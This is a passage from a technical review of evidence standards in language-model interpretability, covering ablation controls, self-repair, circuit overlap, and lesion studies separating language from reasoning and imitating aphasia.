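*Beyond Correctness* (2026) examined controls more directly, but in models that make predictions from tables of data. It audited nine studies and found 18 explicit claims that a semantic component improved predictions. One claim had a control that isolated the component, 11 did not, and the published descriptions were unclear for the other six. The paper does not treat these counts as an estimate for the whole field.

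### Starting from one behaviour

A circuit study usually begins with one behaviour. The researcher writes prompts that elicit it, searches for the components that matter and ablates them. This identifies a set of components A and a behaviour X, but finding a second set B and a second behaviour Y would mean repeating the search. The results table therefore covers a single task, often with random heads as the only comparison. That comparison can show that A matters more for X than arbitrary heads do, but not that A matters more for X than for Y.

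The remedy is to search for circuits on several tasks and test every circuit on every task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, did this in five models with six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, indirect-object sentences and school science questions. They estimated how much each component affected the answer on each of 1,000 examples per task. A task's circuit consisted of the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of those examples. They then set each circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples of each task.

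Their specificity gap compares the lesions on one task:

gap(X) = drop in X from ablating X's circuit − average drop in X from ablating the other five circuits

They built one set of circuits from attention heads and feedforward blocks and another from individual neurons. They estimated effects with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP. "Reuse" in the table is the share of a typical example's important components that belong to the task's circuit.

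| Circuit built from | Gap in points (EAP-IG / RelP) | Median reuse (EAP-IG / RelP) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and feedforward blocks | 0.7 / 5.4 | 88.6% / 78.4% |
| Neurons | 29.4 / 26.8 | 3.9% / 4.5% |

The circuits of heads and blocks would have passed a one-way test. On most tasks, ablating them did more damage than ablating the same number and type of random components. But ablating another task's circuit did nearly as much damage, because the circuits overlapped. With EAP-IG, two tasks' circuits shared on average 56% of their combined components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, 14 of them feedforward blocks.

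Li and Subramani also ablated the components that belonged to one task's circuit but not to another's. Ablating those exclusive to addition removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For every other task, ablating the exclusive components reduced accuracy on the other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

The neuron circuits were far more specific, but they left out most of the neurons that mattered for any given example. The gap is also an average over five other circuits, so one of them could still affect the task even when the gap is large. Li and Subramani's results support the general claim that neuron circuits are specific better than they support any particular double dissociation.

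### Controls that miss the damage

Some studies test a second task but choose one on which damage would not show. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, the control task for a set of five copying heads was arithmetic, on which GPT-2 Small already scored 0%, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. Ablating the heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.412 on copying and, by subtraction, about 0.273 on arithmetic. The difference of 0.139 was not clearly larger than the difference produced by ablating random heads (p = 0.078), and it shrank to 0.056 in a larger rerun (p = 0.274). The same test supported specificity in a smaller model, DistilGPT2 (p = 0.001).

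A coarse measure can have the same effect as a low baseline. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), the interventions were usually too weak to change a model's top choice of next token. For one model, the measured effect on written answers was exactly zero in 1,126 of 1,164 cases. The paper attributes these zeros to the measure's coarseness and does not count them as evidence of sparing.

Broad benchmarks have a different weakness because they average over many abilities. Suppose a benchmark covers 50 subjects and a model scores 70% on each. A lesion that lowers the score on one subject to 25% reduces the overall score by only 0.9 points. A nearly unchanged overall score therefore does not rule out the loss of an entire subject.

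In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) steered multimodal models (text, audio and images) towards emotions such as joy. To check for side effects, they measured accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems, which rose from 16% to 18%, and perplexity, which rose from 5.62 to 8.39. Higher perplexity means that a model predicts text less well. They concluded that steering did not harm basic abilities, although accuracy could not have fallen far from 16%.

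Neither measure could show whether the joy direction also changed other emotions. To test this, the researchers steered with each of five emotions and scored the resulting text for all five. Each emotion's specificity score was the change in that emotion minus the largest change in any other. Only joy exceeded their threshold of 0.15 in both models, scoring 0.363 and 0.469. A small table of closely related tasks was therefore more informative about specificity than the broad benchmarks.

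### Ablating and steering the same target

Suppose that subtracting a direction makes a model less sycophantic (less inclined to agree with whatever the user believes) and adding it makes the model more sycophantic. Together, these results are good evidence that the direction influences sycophancy. But they concern only one direction and one behaviour, and they would have been the same if the direction controlled politeness in general.

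This problem appears in papers that use two kinds of intervention on only one target and measure only one behaviour. *The Neuroscience Lens* recommends describing such a result as a "real mechanism, not shown task-specific". Scoring a second behaviour, such as politeness, under both interventions would test specificity. Testing the converse would also require intervening on a second direction, to see whether it affects politeness but not the original behaviour.

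### How self-repair hides effects

Ablating one component can change what other components do. Kevin Wang and colleagues found this in the indirect-object circuit, where "name-mover" heads copy the right name to the output. When they ablated these heads, other heads that had contributed little, which they called backup heads, began to copy the name instead. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation after ablating whole layers of a model on a set of factual prompts, and named it the Hydra effect.

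Self-repair happens within a single forward pass, without any change to the model's weights:

1. In the intact model, head A adds evidence for the correct answer to the activations that later layers receive.
2. The researcher ablates A, so this evidence is missing.
3. Later components respond to the altered activations. A backup head may add more evidence for the answer, and neurons that normally cancel part of A's output may stop doing so.
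4. The score falls by less than A had contributed, or does not fall at all.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much of a head's contribution comes back. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through later components. They define self-repair as:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

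If ablating a head removes its entire direct effect of 0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The ablation then shows less than half of the head's contribution.

They measured this on a million tokens of ordinary training text for Pythia-1B, and repeated the test on models of other sizes and families. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair. It was usually incomplete, and it varied so much between tokens that the average is a poor guide to any one prompt. Sometimes the model did better without the head. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists the Hydra effect among the factors that determine how specific an intervention is.

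Some self-repair needs no backup component. Before a model computes its logits, it divides its activations by a number, S, that reflects their overall size. Ablating a head often makes the activations smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains is amplified. Rushing and Nanda give the resulting change as:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

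If the original logit is 15, the ratio S/S′ is 1.02 and a head loses a direct effect of 0.5, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% difference in scaling therefore offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism may account for about 30% of self-repair. The scaling effect also depends on the ablation method. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the ratio was above 1 on about 91% of tokens with resample ablation and on all of them with zero ablation.

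Self-repair can make a task seem unaffected when a head that normally contributes to it is ablated. Suppose head A contributes to tasks X and Y, and head H can replace it only on Y. Ablating A could then impair X while leaving performance on Y intact.

| Ablated | Task X | Task Y |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 90% |
| A | 50% | 88% |
| H | 90% | 89% |
| A and H | 49% | 55% |

Ablating A alone looks like a single dissociation. Ablating A and H together lowers Y by 35 points, although ablating them separately lowers it by only 2 and 1. The model therefore needs at least one of them for Y, and the 88% was not evidence that A plays no part in it. As a control, the researcher should also ablate A together with random heads from H's layer, since a larger lesion may do more damage regardless of which heads it includes.

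A backup component can hide the converse effect in the same way. If B normally supports Y but a backup takes over when B is ablated, the ablation has no effect and the study ends with a one-way result. Ablating both B and its backup might impair Y and spare X, which would complete the double dissociation.

To find candidates for H, a researcher can measure the direct effect of every later component with A intact and with A ablated, and look for increases. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) points out that this kind of backup appears only after the first cause is removed. The case is harder when two components are both active and each is enough to produce the answer. Ablating either one alone changes nothing, so the researcher has no clue about which pair to test. Mueller noted that nobody had yet demonstrated this case in a large language model.

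Joint ablation cannot remove the part of self-repair that comes from rescaling, because there is no backup component to ablate. Holding S at its original value while ablating the head removes that part. *Causal Interventions* recommends treating the effect of a single ablation as a lower bound on a component's role. This is a sensible warning about compensation, but an ablation can also exaggerate the role if the replacement value disrupts later layers.

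### When one task depends on the other

Sometimes a study finds only one direction of effect because no part of the system could produce the converse effect. Suppose a model finds the language spoken in Paris in two steps. Component A maps "Paris" to "France", and component B maps "France" to "French".

| | Name the country | Name the language |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion to A | Falls | Falls |
| Lesion to B | Holds | Falls |

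Lesioning B produces a single dissociation. No lesion can produce the opposite one, because any lesion that stops the model from finding the country also stops it from finding the language. The memory model of the 1960s had the same structure, which is why KF's case counted against it.

A missing converse does not establish such a chain, however. The same table could come from a single resource if naming the language simply needs more of it. An interchange intervention can separate the two explanations, since they predict different answers and not just lower scores. The researcher runs the model on Paris and copies in states from a run on Tokyo:

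| State copied from the Tokyo run | Country answer | Language answer |
|---|---|---|
| A's output | Japan | Japanese |
| B's output | France | Japanese |
| A's output, with B's output held at its Paris value | Japan | French |

If the model gives these answers on new cities, the researcher can claim that the language answer depends on the country and that the dependence runs through B. A shortage of a general resource would not explain why the answers switch to those for Tokyo. The last row shows that A's output can change the country without affecting the language when the researcher blocks the route between them.

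*Criterion I3 — Specificity* requires a similar contrast, in which swapping a state changes the answers it should control but barely affects a control variable. Here, copying B's output should hardly ever change the country. Lin and Liu caution that when a method searches for the state to swap, a high success rate may come from the search rather than from a variable the model normally uses.

The model might also have a shortcut from "Paris" straight to "French". Lesioning A could then impair the country answer and spare the language answer. Combined with the effect of lesioning B, this would give at least part of a crossed pattern. A researcher who has shown that A affects B and B affects the language answer still has to test whether A affects that answer. Mueller illustrates this with a boulder that rolls towards a hiker. The hiker ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking,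 but would also have survived if the boulder had never moved.

A study may also lack a converse effect because the two tasks share components. Li and Subramani suggest that models may learn operations that serve many tasks, and that this reuse might help them generalise. If so, the overlap between circuits for different tasks is partly a property of the models, not only a failure of the search. There is some reason to doubt this, because the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components. This was less overlap than EAP-IG found between different tasks.

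### A gap between reading and steering

Some papers use "dissociation" for a weaker finding. Wang, Dang and colleagues use the word when the layer where a probe identifies an emotion most accurately differs from the layer where steering changes that emotion most.

| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for probing | Best layer for steering | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 | 7 |
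| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 9 |

Before the cross-model comparison, the researchers had decided that either of two results would count as a dissociation: a gap of at least five layers between the peaks for probing accuracy and steering effect, or a correlation below 0.30 between the two measures across layers. All three models met the first criterion and none met the second, with correlations from 0.36 to 0.55. The two measures peak at different layers, but layers that are better for probing still tend to be somewhat better for steering.

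The paper's headline result is that steering in the middle-to-late layers was about 26 times as effective as steering at the best probing layer, but this compares steering four layers at once (a change of 0.549) with steering one (0.021). Steering layer 18 alone produced a change of 0.152, about 7 times the change at the probing layer. Neither ratio is stable, because the confidence interval for the change at the probing layer includes zero. In MiniCPM, steering four layers towards joy also had no clear effect (0.022), so its best steering layer is hard to interpret.

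This finding matters for designing a double dissociation, although it isn't one itself, since both measurements concern the same emotion and only one involves an intervention. If a researcher uses a probe to choose the layer at which to steer B, and steering there has no effect on Y, that layer may be the wrong place to intervene. The study would then lack the converse effect, but that would be little evidence about whether B serves Y.

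### Which claims need the converse

A researcher who claims only that component A contributes to task X needs to show only that ablating A lowers performance on X more than comparable random lesions do, on new items. A double dissociation also requires finding a component B whose ablation impairs a second task Y but spares X. A full comparison of six circuits on six tasks involves 36 circuit-task pairs. When X depends on Y, a double dissociation is impossible because impairing Y also impairs X. If journals required double dissociations for every claim, they would favour functions that happen to separate cleanly and leave out those that share components or run in sequence.

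| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A contributes to X | Ablating A lowers X more than matched random lesions do |
| A can produce X in this network | Restoring or steering A produces X |
| A matters more for X than for Y | The drops in X and Y differ, on comparable scales |
| A and B contribute separately to X and Y | Each lesion does more damage to its own task than the other lesion does |
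| A is specific to X | Ablating A spares a range of tasks close to X, with self-repair ruled out |

The converse matters most for a claim that X and Y have separate mechanisms. It is not enough to show that A is specific to X, because we can't learn from lesioning B whether A also serves a third task. To find that out, the researcher has to lesion A and test more tasks.

A claim about what A does within X needs yet another kind of evidence. *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* distinguishes showing that a head belongs to the indirect-object circuit from showing that it is a name-mover. Ablation can show that the head belongs to the circuit. For the name-mover claim, the head's weights should be suited to copying names, and predictions based on that label should hold up in separate tests. Evidence from a second circuit would add little support for either claim.

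A distinctive error can also partly substitute for a second target. Another *Case Study* on the Mechanistic Validity site is about heads that stop a model from copying words where copying would be inappropriate. Ablating them increases inappropriate copying in particular, while ablating general-purpose heads does not. General damage is unlikely to explain this result, although the case study notes that it comes from only one method of ablation. The result also does not show which other mechanism might be separate from this one.

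### What a one-way study should disclose

Lin and Liu propose that researchers should state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim, name the strategy that supports it, and list the assumptions. Researchers should also test at least one assumption, or describe what evidence would count against it, and explain how their conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. Lin and Liu leave the choice of causal framework to the researcher.

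In *Position* (February 2026), Joshi, Mueller and colleagues say more specifically that the claim should state the quantity the study estimates (the estimand), the interventions it considers, and the hypotheses its evidence cannot tell apart (the equivalence class). On their account, an ablation that changes behaviour supports a claim about that ablation on the tested prompts, but it does not show that the researcher has found the only place where the model produces the behaviour. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) offer a common causal language for patching, steering and other methods, which should make such claims easier to compare.

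The equivalence class, meaning the set of hypotheses that fit the results, is more useful for judging a dissociation. If ablating a component impairs task X but not task Y, the remaining hypotheses include a component specific to X, a shared resource that X needs more of, a shared component with a backup on Y, and a chain in which X depends on Y. Finding the converse, an ablation that impairs Y but not X, rules out the shared resource under the assumptions behind Shallice's argument, and makes a simple chain untenable. Ruling out the backup requires ablating it together with the shared component.

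Neither proposal requires researchers to test the converse. Under Lin and Liu's rules, researchers could state the assumption that A is specific to X, test a different assumption and stop. Lin and Liu acknowledge the objection that such statements could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to look for substantive assumptions. The low agreement between their coders suggests that reviewers would need clear examples.

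A paper could adequately report a one-way result in two sentences: "Zero-ablating these five heads lowered accuracy on continent questions by 30 points and on language questions by at most 5. We did not look for heads whose ablation hurts language questions more than continent questions, or test whether other heads compensated on the language questions."

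## Language and reasoning in language models

In the human brain, some areas respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of made-up words. Many neuroscientists call these areas the language network and hold that arithmetic, computer code and reasoning about other people's beliefs rely on other areas. In 2024, Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues suggested that language models might reason better if they had a similar division. They distinguished formal competence, which is getting the form of language right, from functional competence, which is using language to reason, recall facts or follow a story. The claim that existing models already have such a division predicts four cells:

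| | Language tasks | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion to the language parts | Performance falls | Performance holds |
| Lesion to the reasoning parts | Performance holds | Performance falls |

A language model receives its reasoning problems as text, so a lesion that stopped it from understanding sentences would lower both its language and reasoning scores. A language lesion can leave reasoning intact only if the language tasks test something that reasoning does not need, such as choosing between "is" and "are".

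### Units that respond to sentences

In 2025, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues used the localizer, a method from brain imaging, to study a "language network" in language models. They selected the units whose activations differed most between sentences and lists of non-words, then set those units to zero. Performance on language tasks fell, which is one of the four results a double dissociation requires. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same approach gave mixed results for reasoning. Without a dependable set of reasoning units to remove, the effects of removing them on language and reasoning tasks remain unknown. The mixed results could mean that reasoning has no units of its own, that the localizer selected the wrong ones, or that other units compensated for them.

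The top left cell is also open to doubt. A few units in a language model have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and even storing their values imprecisely can ruin the model. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) point out that a search for units with large differences in activation tends to pick up these outliers. Setting them to zero would damage the model's language ability, but probably all its other abilities too.

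*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) extends the method to mathematics and to reasoning about other minds, in 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. It compares each lesion with lesions of random units and of the least active units. Neither comparison controls for outliers, because random draws mostly miss them and the least active units exclude them. A fairer control would lesion random units with equally large activations.

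### Two ways to compare circuits

Hanna and colleagues instead looked for circuits in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Their formal tasks included subject-verb agreement and forming the plural of an invented noun. Their functional tasks included naming a country's capital and tracking which object is in which box. For each task, they ranked the connections between components by estimated importance. They then kept the smallest top-ranked set that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance when every other connection carried activations from an altered prompt.

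They compared the circuits in two ways. Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Cross-task faithfulness measures how well one task's circuit performs another task:

F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

Here m is the full model's score on the second task, m_C is the score with only the first task's circuit intact, and m_∅ is the score when the whole model runs on the altered prompt. A value of 1 means the first task's circuit does as well on the second task as the full model.

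| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 and 0.05 (one value for each direction) |

The circuits for formal tasks overlapped with one another only slightly more than with the circuits for functional tasks, and grouping the tasks by overlap did not separate the two kinds. Grouping them by cross-task faithfulness put all the formal tasks in one group, separate from the functional tasks. This separation was clearer when the circuits consisted of whole components or neurons instead of connections.

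The measures disagree because overlap counts every connection equally. Suppose a task's circuit has 100 connections, and 10 of them account for 80% of its performance. A second circuit of 100 connections that shares only those 10 with it has an overlap of 10/190, or 0.05, but could do most of the task. A third circuit of the same size that shares 50 of the other 90 has an overlap of 50/150, or 0.33, but could do only about 11% of the task. These estimates assume that the connections' contributions add up, which is rarely quite true. Overlap also depends on the circuits' relative sizes. On average, the agreement circuit contained 0.71% of a model's connections and the circuit for recalling the colours of objects contained 3.00%, so their overlap could not exceed about 0.24 even if one contained the other.

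Hanna and colleagues consider cross-task faithfulness a valid measure because it takes importance into account, but the separation they found with it is modest. A typical formal circuit recovered only about a tenth of the performance on another formal task, so the formal tasks are far from sharing a common language system.

Neither measure fills any of the four cells, since cross-task faithfulness tests only whether a circuit is sufficient for another task. Every circuit in the study included all the model's feedforward blocks. Lesioning the whole agreement circuit would therefore remove those blocks and very probably ruin reasoning as well, even though the agreement circuit cannot do reasoning tasks on its own.

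### Forty-six tasks in six large models

Han and colleagues lesioned six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Their 46 tasks cover language (mostly grammatical agreement), formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Average baseline accuracy was between 81% and 85% in each domain, so the domains are well matched.

Each item is a pair of prompts with different correct answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For every neuron in the feedforward blocks, they calculated:

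attribution = (activation on original − activation on alternative) × gradient

The gradient measures how strongly the model's preference for the right answer responds to that neuron. Each task's lesion consisted of the top 0.1% of neurons with positive scores, between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

They tested every lesion on the other 45 tasks, for a total of 2,070 lesion-task pairs. To test the addition neurons on a syllogism, for example, they ran the model on the syllogism but set those neurons to the values they take on the syllogism's alternative version. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the lesion's original task and the tested task belonged to the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they did not. The difference appeared in all six models.

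| Domain | Tasks | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains | Drop from lesions for other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Formal reasoning has the most influence on the headline figure because it accounts for 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs. Weighting the four domains equally lowers the same-domain average to 19.1 points, still about eight times the cross-domain average.

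These results compare each domain with all the others combined, so they do not directly show whether any two domains form a double dissociation. But they do limit how much one domain's lesions could have lowered scores in another. Language lesions lowered scores on the 38 tasks outside language by 0.46 points on average, or about 17.5 points in total. If the whole loss fell on the nine social tasks, their scores would drop by an average of 1.9 points. The same calculation for each pair of domains, in both directions, gives the upper limits in this matrix. It assumes that no lesion raised the average score of an entire domain.

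| Lesion | Language | Formal | Physical | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | at most 0.9 | at most 1.9 | at most 1.9 |
| Formal | at most 0.7 | 32.0 | at most 7.8 | at most 6.9 |
| Physical | at most 1.6 | at most 5.5 | 16.0 | at most 15.3 |
| Social | at most 1.6 | at most 3.7 | at most 8.2 | 7.9 |

On these averages, language forms a double dissociation with each kind of reasoning. Formal reasoning also forms one with physical and social reasoning when the lesions are compared on each task, although the spared domain might lose several points. Physical and social reasoning may not form one, since physical lesions could lower social scores by up to 15 points, about twice as much as social lesions do. Only the contrasts for social reasoning were not statistically significant (p = 0.074 and p = 0.146). The evidence for a separate social system is therefore much weaker than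 the evidence for separating language from reasoning.

Domain averages can also hide large drops in individual cases. The average drop of 0.46 points covers 304 pairs, each combining a language lesion with a task from another domain. Seven drops of 20 points, with no change in the other pairs, would produce that average.

### What the neurons are needed for

The main experiment used counterfactual ablation, which can push a model towards a wrong answer. Han and colleagues repeated the lesions in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, with mean and zero ablation. The table shows the drops on other tasks in the same domain.

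| Domain | Value from the alternative prompt | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Drops across domains were even smaller, between 0.3 and 1.3 points, so the ordering holds. But removing the physical neurons' information through mean ablation lowered performance on physical reasoning by less than 2 points, which a researcher using a 5-point threshold would not count as an impairment. The large drops in the main experiment show that these neurons can change the answer when they carry misleading information, but are weaker evidence that the model depends on them.

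Selectivity also depends on the size of the lesion. In the same model, with replacement values from the alternative prompt, lesions of 0.1% lowered scores by 18.3 points within a domain and 2.0 points across domains. Lesions of 5% lowered them by 43.0 and 16.6 points. The most important neurons are specialised, but the larger population that also influences the answers is much less so. Li and Subramani's neuron circuits had the same limitation.

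Han and colleagues give one example that they call a double dissociation. They asked the model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. With the language neurons set to zero, the model got the physics right but made grammatical errors. With the physical-reasoning neurons set to zero, it wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions. The example illustrates the pattern, but it covers only one question and used the 5% lesions.

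### Whether shared wording explains the domains

Physical tasks mention objects and materials, and social tasks mention people and feelings. Neurons that respond to those topics could produce the same groups without doing any reasoning.

Han and colleagues tested whether wording alone created the domains by using GPT-2 Small, which can do the language tasks but not the others. It answered both versions of an item correctly 77% of the time in the language domain and 3% to 9% of the time in the reasoning domains. The reasoning scores were below the 25% expected from guessing because GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer for both versions. If wording alone created the domains, GPT-2's neurons should show them too. The effect of domain on overlap was weaker in GPT-2 (d = 0.37, against at least 0.68 in each large model) and almost disappeared without the language tasks.

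This is useful evidence, but GPT-2 is hundreds of times smaller than the other models and probably also represents the topics less well. A better comparison would be a model of similar size that represents the content of the prompts well but fails the tasks.

They also measured the similarity of the prompts directly. Grouping tasks by shared neurons recovered the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Grouping them by textual similarity scored 0.39 with the best measure, which came from SBERT, a model that represents the meaning of whole sentences. Tasks from the same domain still shared more neurons after a statistical adjustment for similarity, but the estimated effect of domain was only 0.14 when the adjustment used SBERT, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 when it used cruder measures. A better measure of meaning might reduce the effect further.

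Both controls concern which neurons the tasks share, and neither involves a lesion. Task format is another possible explanation, since seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples. These objections apply less to formal reasoning, which includes sums in digits and in words as well as logic and code. To test wording and format together, a researcher could write grammar questions about objects and materials, and physical questions in a new template. Ablating the physical neurons should then impair performance on the physical questions but not on the grammar questions.

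### Hierarchical and linear grammars

*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller, 2025) kept wording and format much more constant. Its hierarchical grammars follow the phrase structure of English, Italian or Japanese. Its linear grammars use similar vocabulary but follow rules about word position, such as always inserting "doesn't" as the fifth word. For each grammar, the model saw ten labelled sentences and judged whether a new one was acceptable. Applying an arbitrary rule about position is closer to solving a puzzle than to ordinary language use, so the comparison is relevant to the separation between language and formal reasoning.

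The researchers found the top 1% of neurons for each grammar and combined them into a hierarchical set and a linear set. The linear set was about twice as large because the linear grammars shared fewer neurons, so the researchers trimmed it to match the size of the hierarchical set in every layer. They also drew random sets of the same size, and used mean ablation throughout.

Ablating the hierarchical set lowered accuracy on hierarchical grammars more than ablating the linear set did, and the reverse was true for linear grammars. Random ablations lowered accuracy the least. The models were more accurate on hierarchical grammars before ablation, at least in English and Italian, so the sizes of the two effects are hard to compare. This does not affect comparisons between ablations on the same task. The result is clearer evidence that the two sets contribute separately than that one ability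 is spared when the other is damaged, since ablating the hierarchical set affected linear grammars less but did not necessarily leave accuracy on them unchanged.

The label "hierarchical" is less well supported. The unacceptable sentences in those grammars came from swapping the last two words, as in "a woman reads chapter a". A model could reject this because it ends with an article, without analysing its structure. The hierarchical neurons also influenced judgements of sentences made from invented words, so familiar vocabulary cannot fully explain their effect.

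### Lesions that imitate aphasia

Separating parts of language from one another has been harder. Saha and colleagues separated syntax from semantics only by retrieval, and Saldaña Ulloa withdrew his measures of separate reading and writing. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* had similar difficulty finding "Broca" and "Wernicke" lesions.

Broca's aphasia makes speech halting and ungrammatical, while Wernicke's aphasia leaves it fluent but with little meaning. To imitate each type in a language model's output, a search removed attention heads until a classifier trained on patients' speech gave the model's retelling of Cinderella, or its instructions for making a sandwich, more than a 50% probability of being the target type. The search then restored every head whose removal was unnecessary for reaching that threshold. It reached its target in 54 of 66 attempts, some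 of which targeted general aphasia.

The Broca and Wernicke lesions shared three times as many heads as chance would predict for lesions of their size, and the overlap was significant in 11 of the 13 pairs. When removing a head made the text more Broca-like, it usually made the text more Wernicke-like as well (median rank correlation 0.93).

A double dissociation would require each lesion to produce its own deficit on new material. The lesions produced these deficits in only 1 of 184 scored answers to new prompts. This suggests that the search, which judged each lesion by a single answer, had fitted the lesion to that answer. The damage also extended beyond language. Across all the successful lesions, the log-probability of the correct answer to questions about history and general facts fell by a median of 0.89, which multiplies the probability by about 0.4.

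These results are compatible with the language lesions of Han and colleagues, who damaged a small fraction of neurons instead of whole heads. Li and Subramani found a similar contrast between neurons and heads. It is also unclear whether damaged models resemble patients. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* cites a study by Nathan Roll and colleagues that compared the errors of damaged models with those in clinical aphasia and concluded that the two are not alike.

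Steering worked better on new prompts. The researchers computed one steering direction for each type by subtracting the average activation on healthy speakers' transcripts from the average on patients' transcripts. Two experts then labelled the steered answers, and the table includes a label if either expert gave it.

| Direction added | Broca-like answers | Wernicke-like answers |
|---|---|---|
| Broca | 44 of 76 | 9 of 76 |
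| Wernicke | 13 of 77 | 44 of 77 |

The crossed pattern shows that each of the two directions can produce a type of speech, but not that either is necessary for a language function. The directions are also very similar, with median cosines of 0.79 to 0.90, where 1 means identical. After the researchers removed what both share with aphasia in general, the remaining parts pointed partly in opposite directions (−0.65 to −0.41). Some opposition is expected because the general direction is an average that includes both groups. Still, the two types might partly be opposite ends of one scale, from broken grammar to fluent nonsense. If so, the crossed pattern would not show two separate language functions.

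### A missing component in place of a second lesion

In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) propose an alternative to the classical double dissociation. They start from a component that a model is known to lack and predict which human errors should not appear when the model is damaged.

One study applies double dissociation to a long-standing question about how people name pictures. In one theory, the speaker first selects a word by its meaning and then assembles its sounds. Brain damage that affects the first stage might lead a patient to say "dog" instead of "cat", and damage that affects the second might lead them to say "mat". The model LLaVA 1.6 can name pictures, but it produces pieces of written words and has no component for assembling sounds. Its errors should therefore resemble patients' errors of meaning but not their errors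 of sound.

Yang and colleagues added random noise to the model's weights, one layer at a time, and collected about 37 million naming attempts. For each of eight types of response, they tested whether the pictures that most often produced it in the model also did so in 88 patients with aphasia. Six types showed a correlation, between 0.32 and 0.50 across 175 pictures. The exceptions were real words that sound like the target (0.110) and invented words that don't sound like it (0.084). Yang and colleagues had predicted both exceptions, and they conclude that the two stages can dissociate.

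The prediction was somewhat looser than this suggests. Two of the eight types, including invented words that do sound like the target, were first called ambiguous and only later counted among the six that should match. Both did match, but a failure to match would also have been consistent with the original prediction.

As with drops in score, a significant correlation and a non-significant one may not differ from each other. With 175 pictures, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.25 for a correlation of 0.110, and from about 0.18 to 0.45 for a correlation of 0.32. A direct test of the difference would be more convincing, and so would evidence that patients' rates for the two exceptions are reliable. Rare errors give noisy rates for individual pictures, and noise in the patients' rates weakens any correlation even though the model's own rates were almost perfectly reproducible.

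The most serious difficulty is the premise that the model lacks the component. Nobody designed LLaVA to select words by meaning either, but Yang and colleagues say it learned to do so in training. It might have learned something about sound in the same way, since English spelling is a fairly good guide to pronunciation. They reply that knowing letters is not the same as assembling sounds, and cite the missing correlation for sound-alike errors as confirmation. But the premise is supposed to explain why that correlation is missing, so the missing correlation cannot also establish the premise. An independent check would test whether the model's internal states represent which words rhyme, and whether changing those states changes its errors.

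Even if the component is absent, the design yields only half of a double dissociation, in which the model matches the patients' errors of meaning but not their errors of sound. The missing match could have many causes, including anything else that patients have and the model lacks, such as motor control of the mouth. The other half would need a network with the opposite gap, such as one that converts spelling into speech sounds but has learned nothing about meaning. Damage to that network should reproduce the patients' errors of sound, picture by picture, but not their errors of meaning.

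## Copying, agreement and self-report in language models

A language model can copy a list of words in two ways. It can repeat the tokens one at a time, or it can pick up each word's meaning and then write a word with that meaning. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, tested whether different attention heads do the two jobs. They took the idea from research on reading, in which one route turns letters into sounds and another leads straight from the whole word to its meaning. A patient whose first route no longer worked read "canary" as "parrot". If language models also have two routes, lesions should produce this pattern:

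| | Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Copying nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion to concept heads | Performance falls | Performance holds |
| Lesion to token heads | Performance holds | Performance falls |

### Two routes for copying

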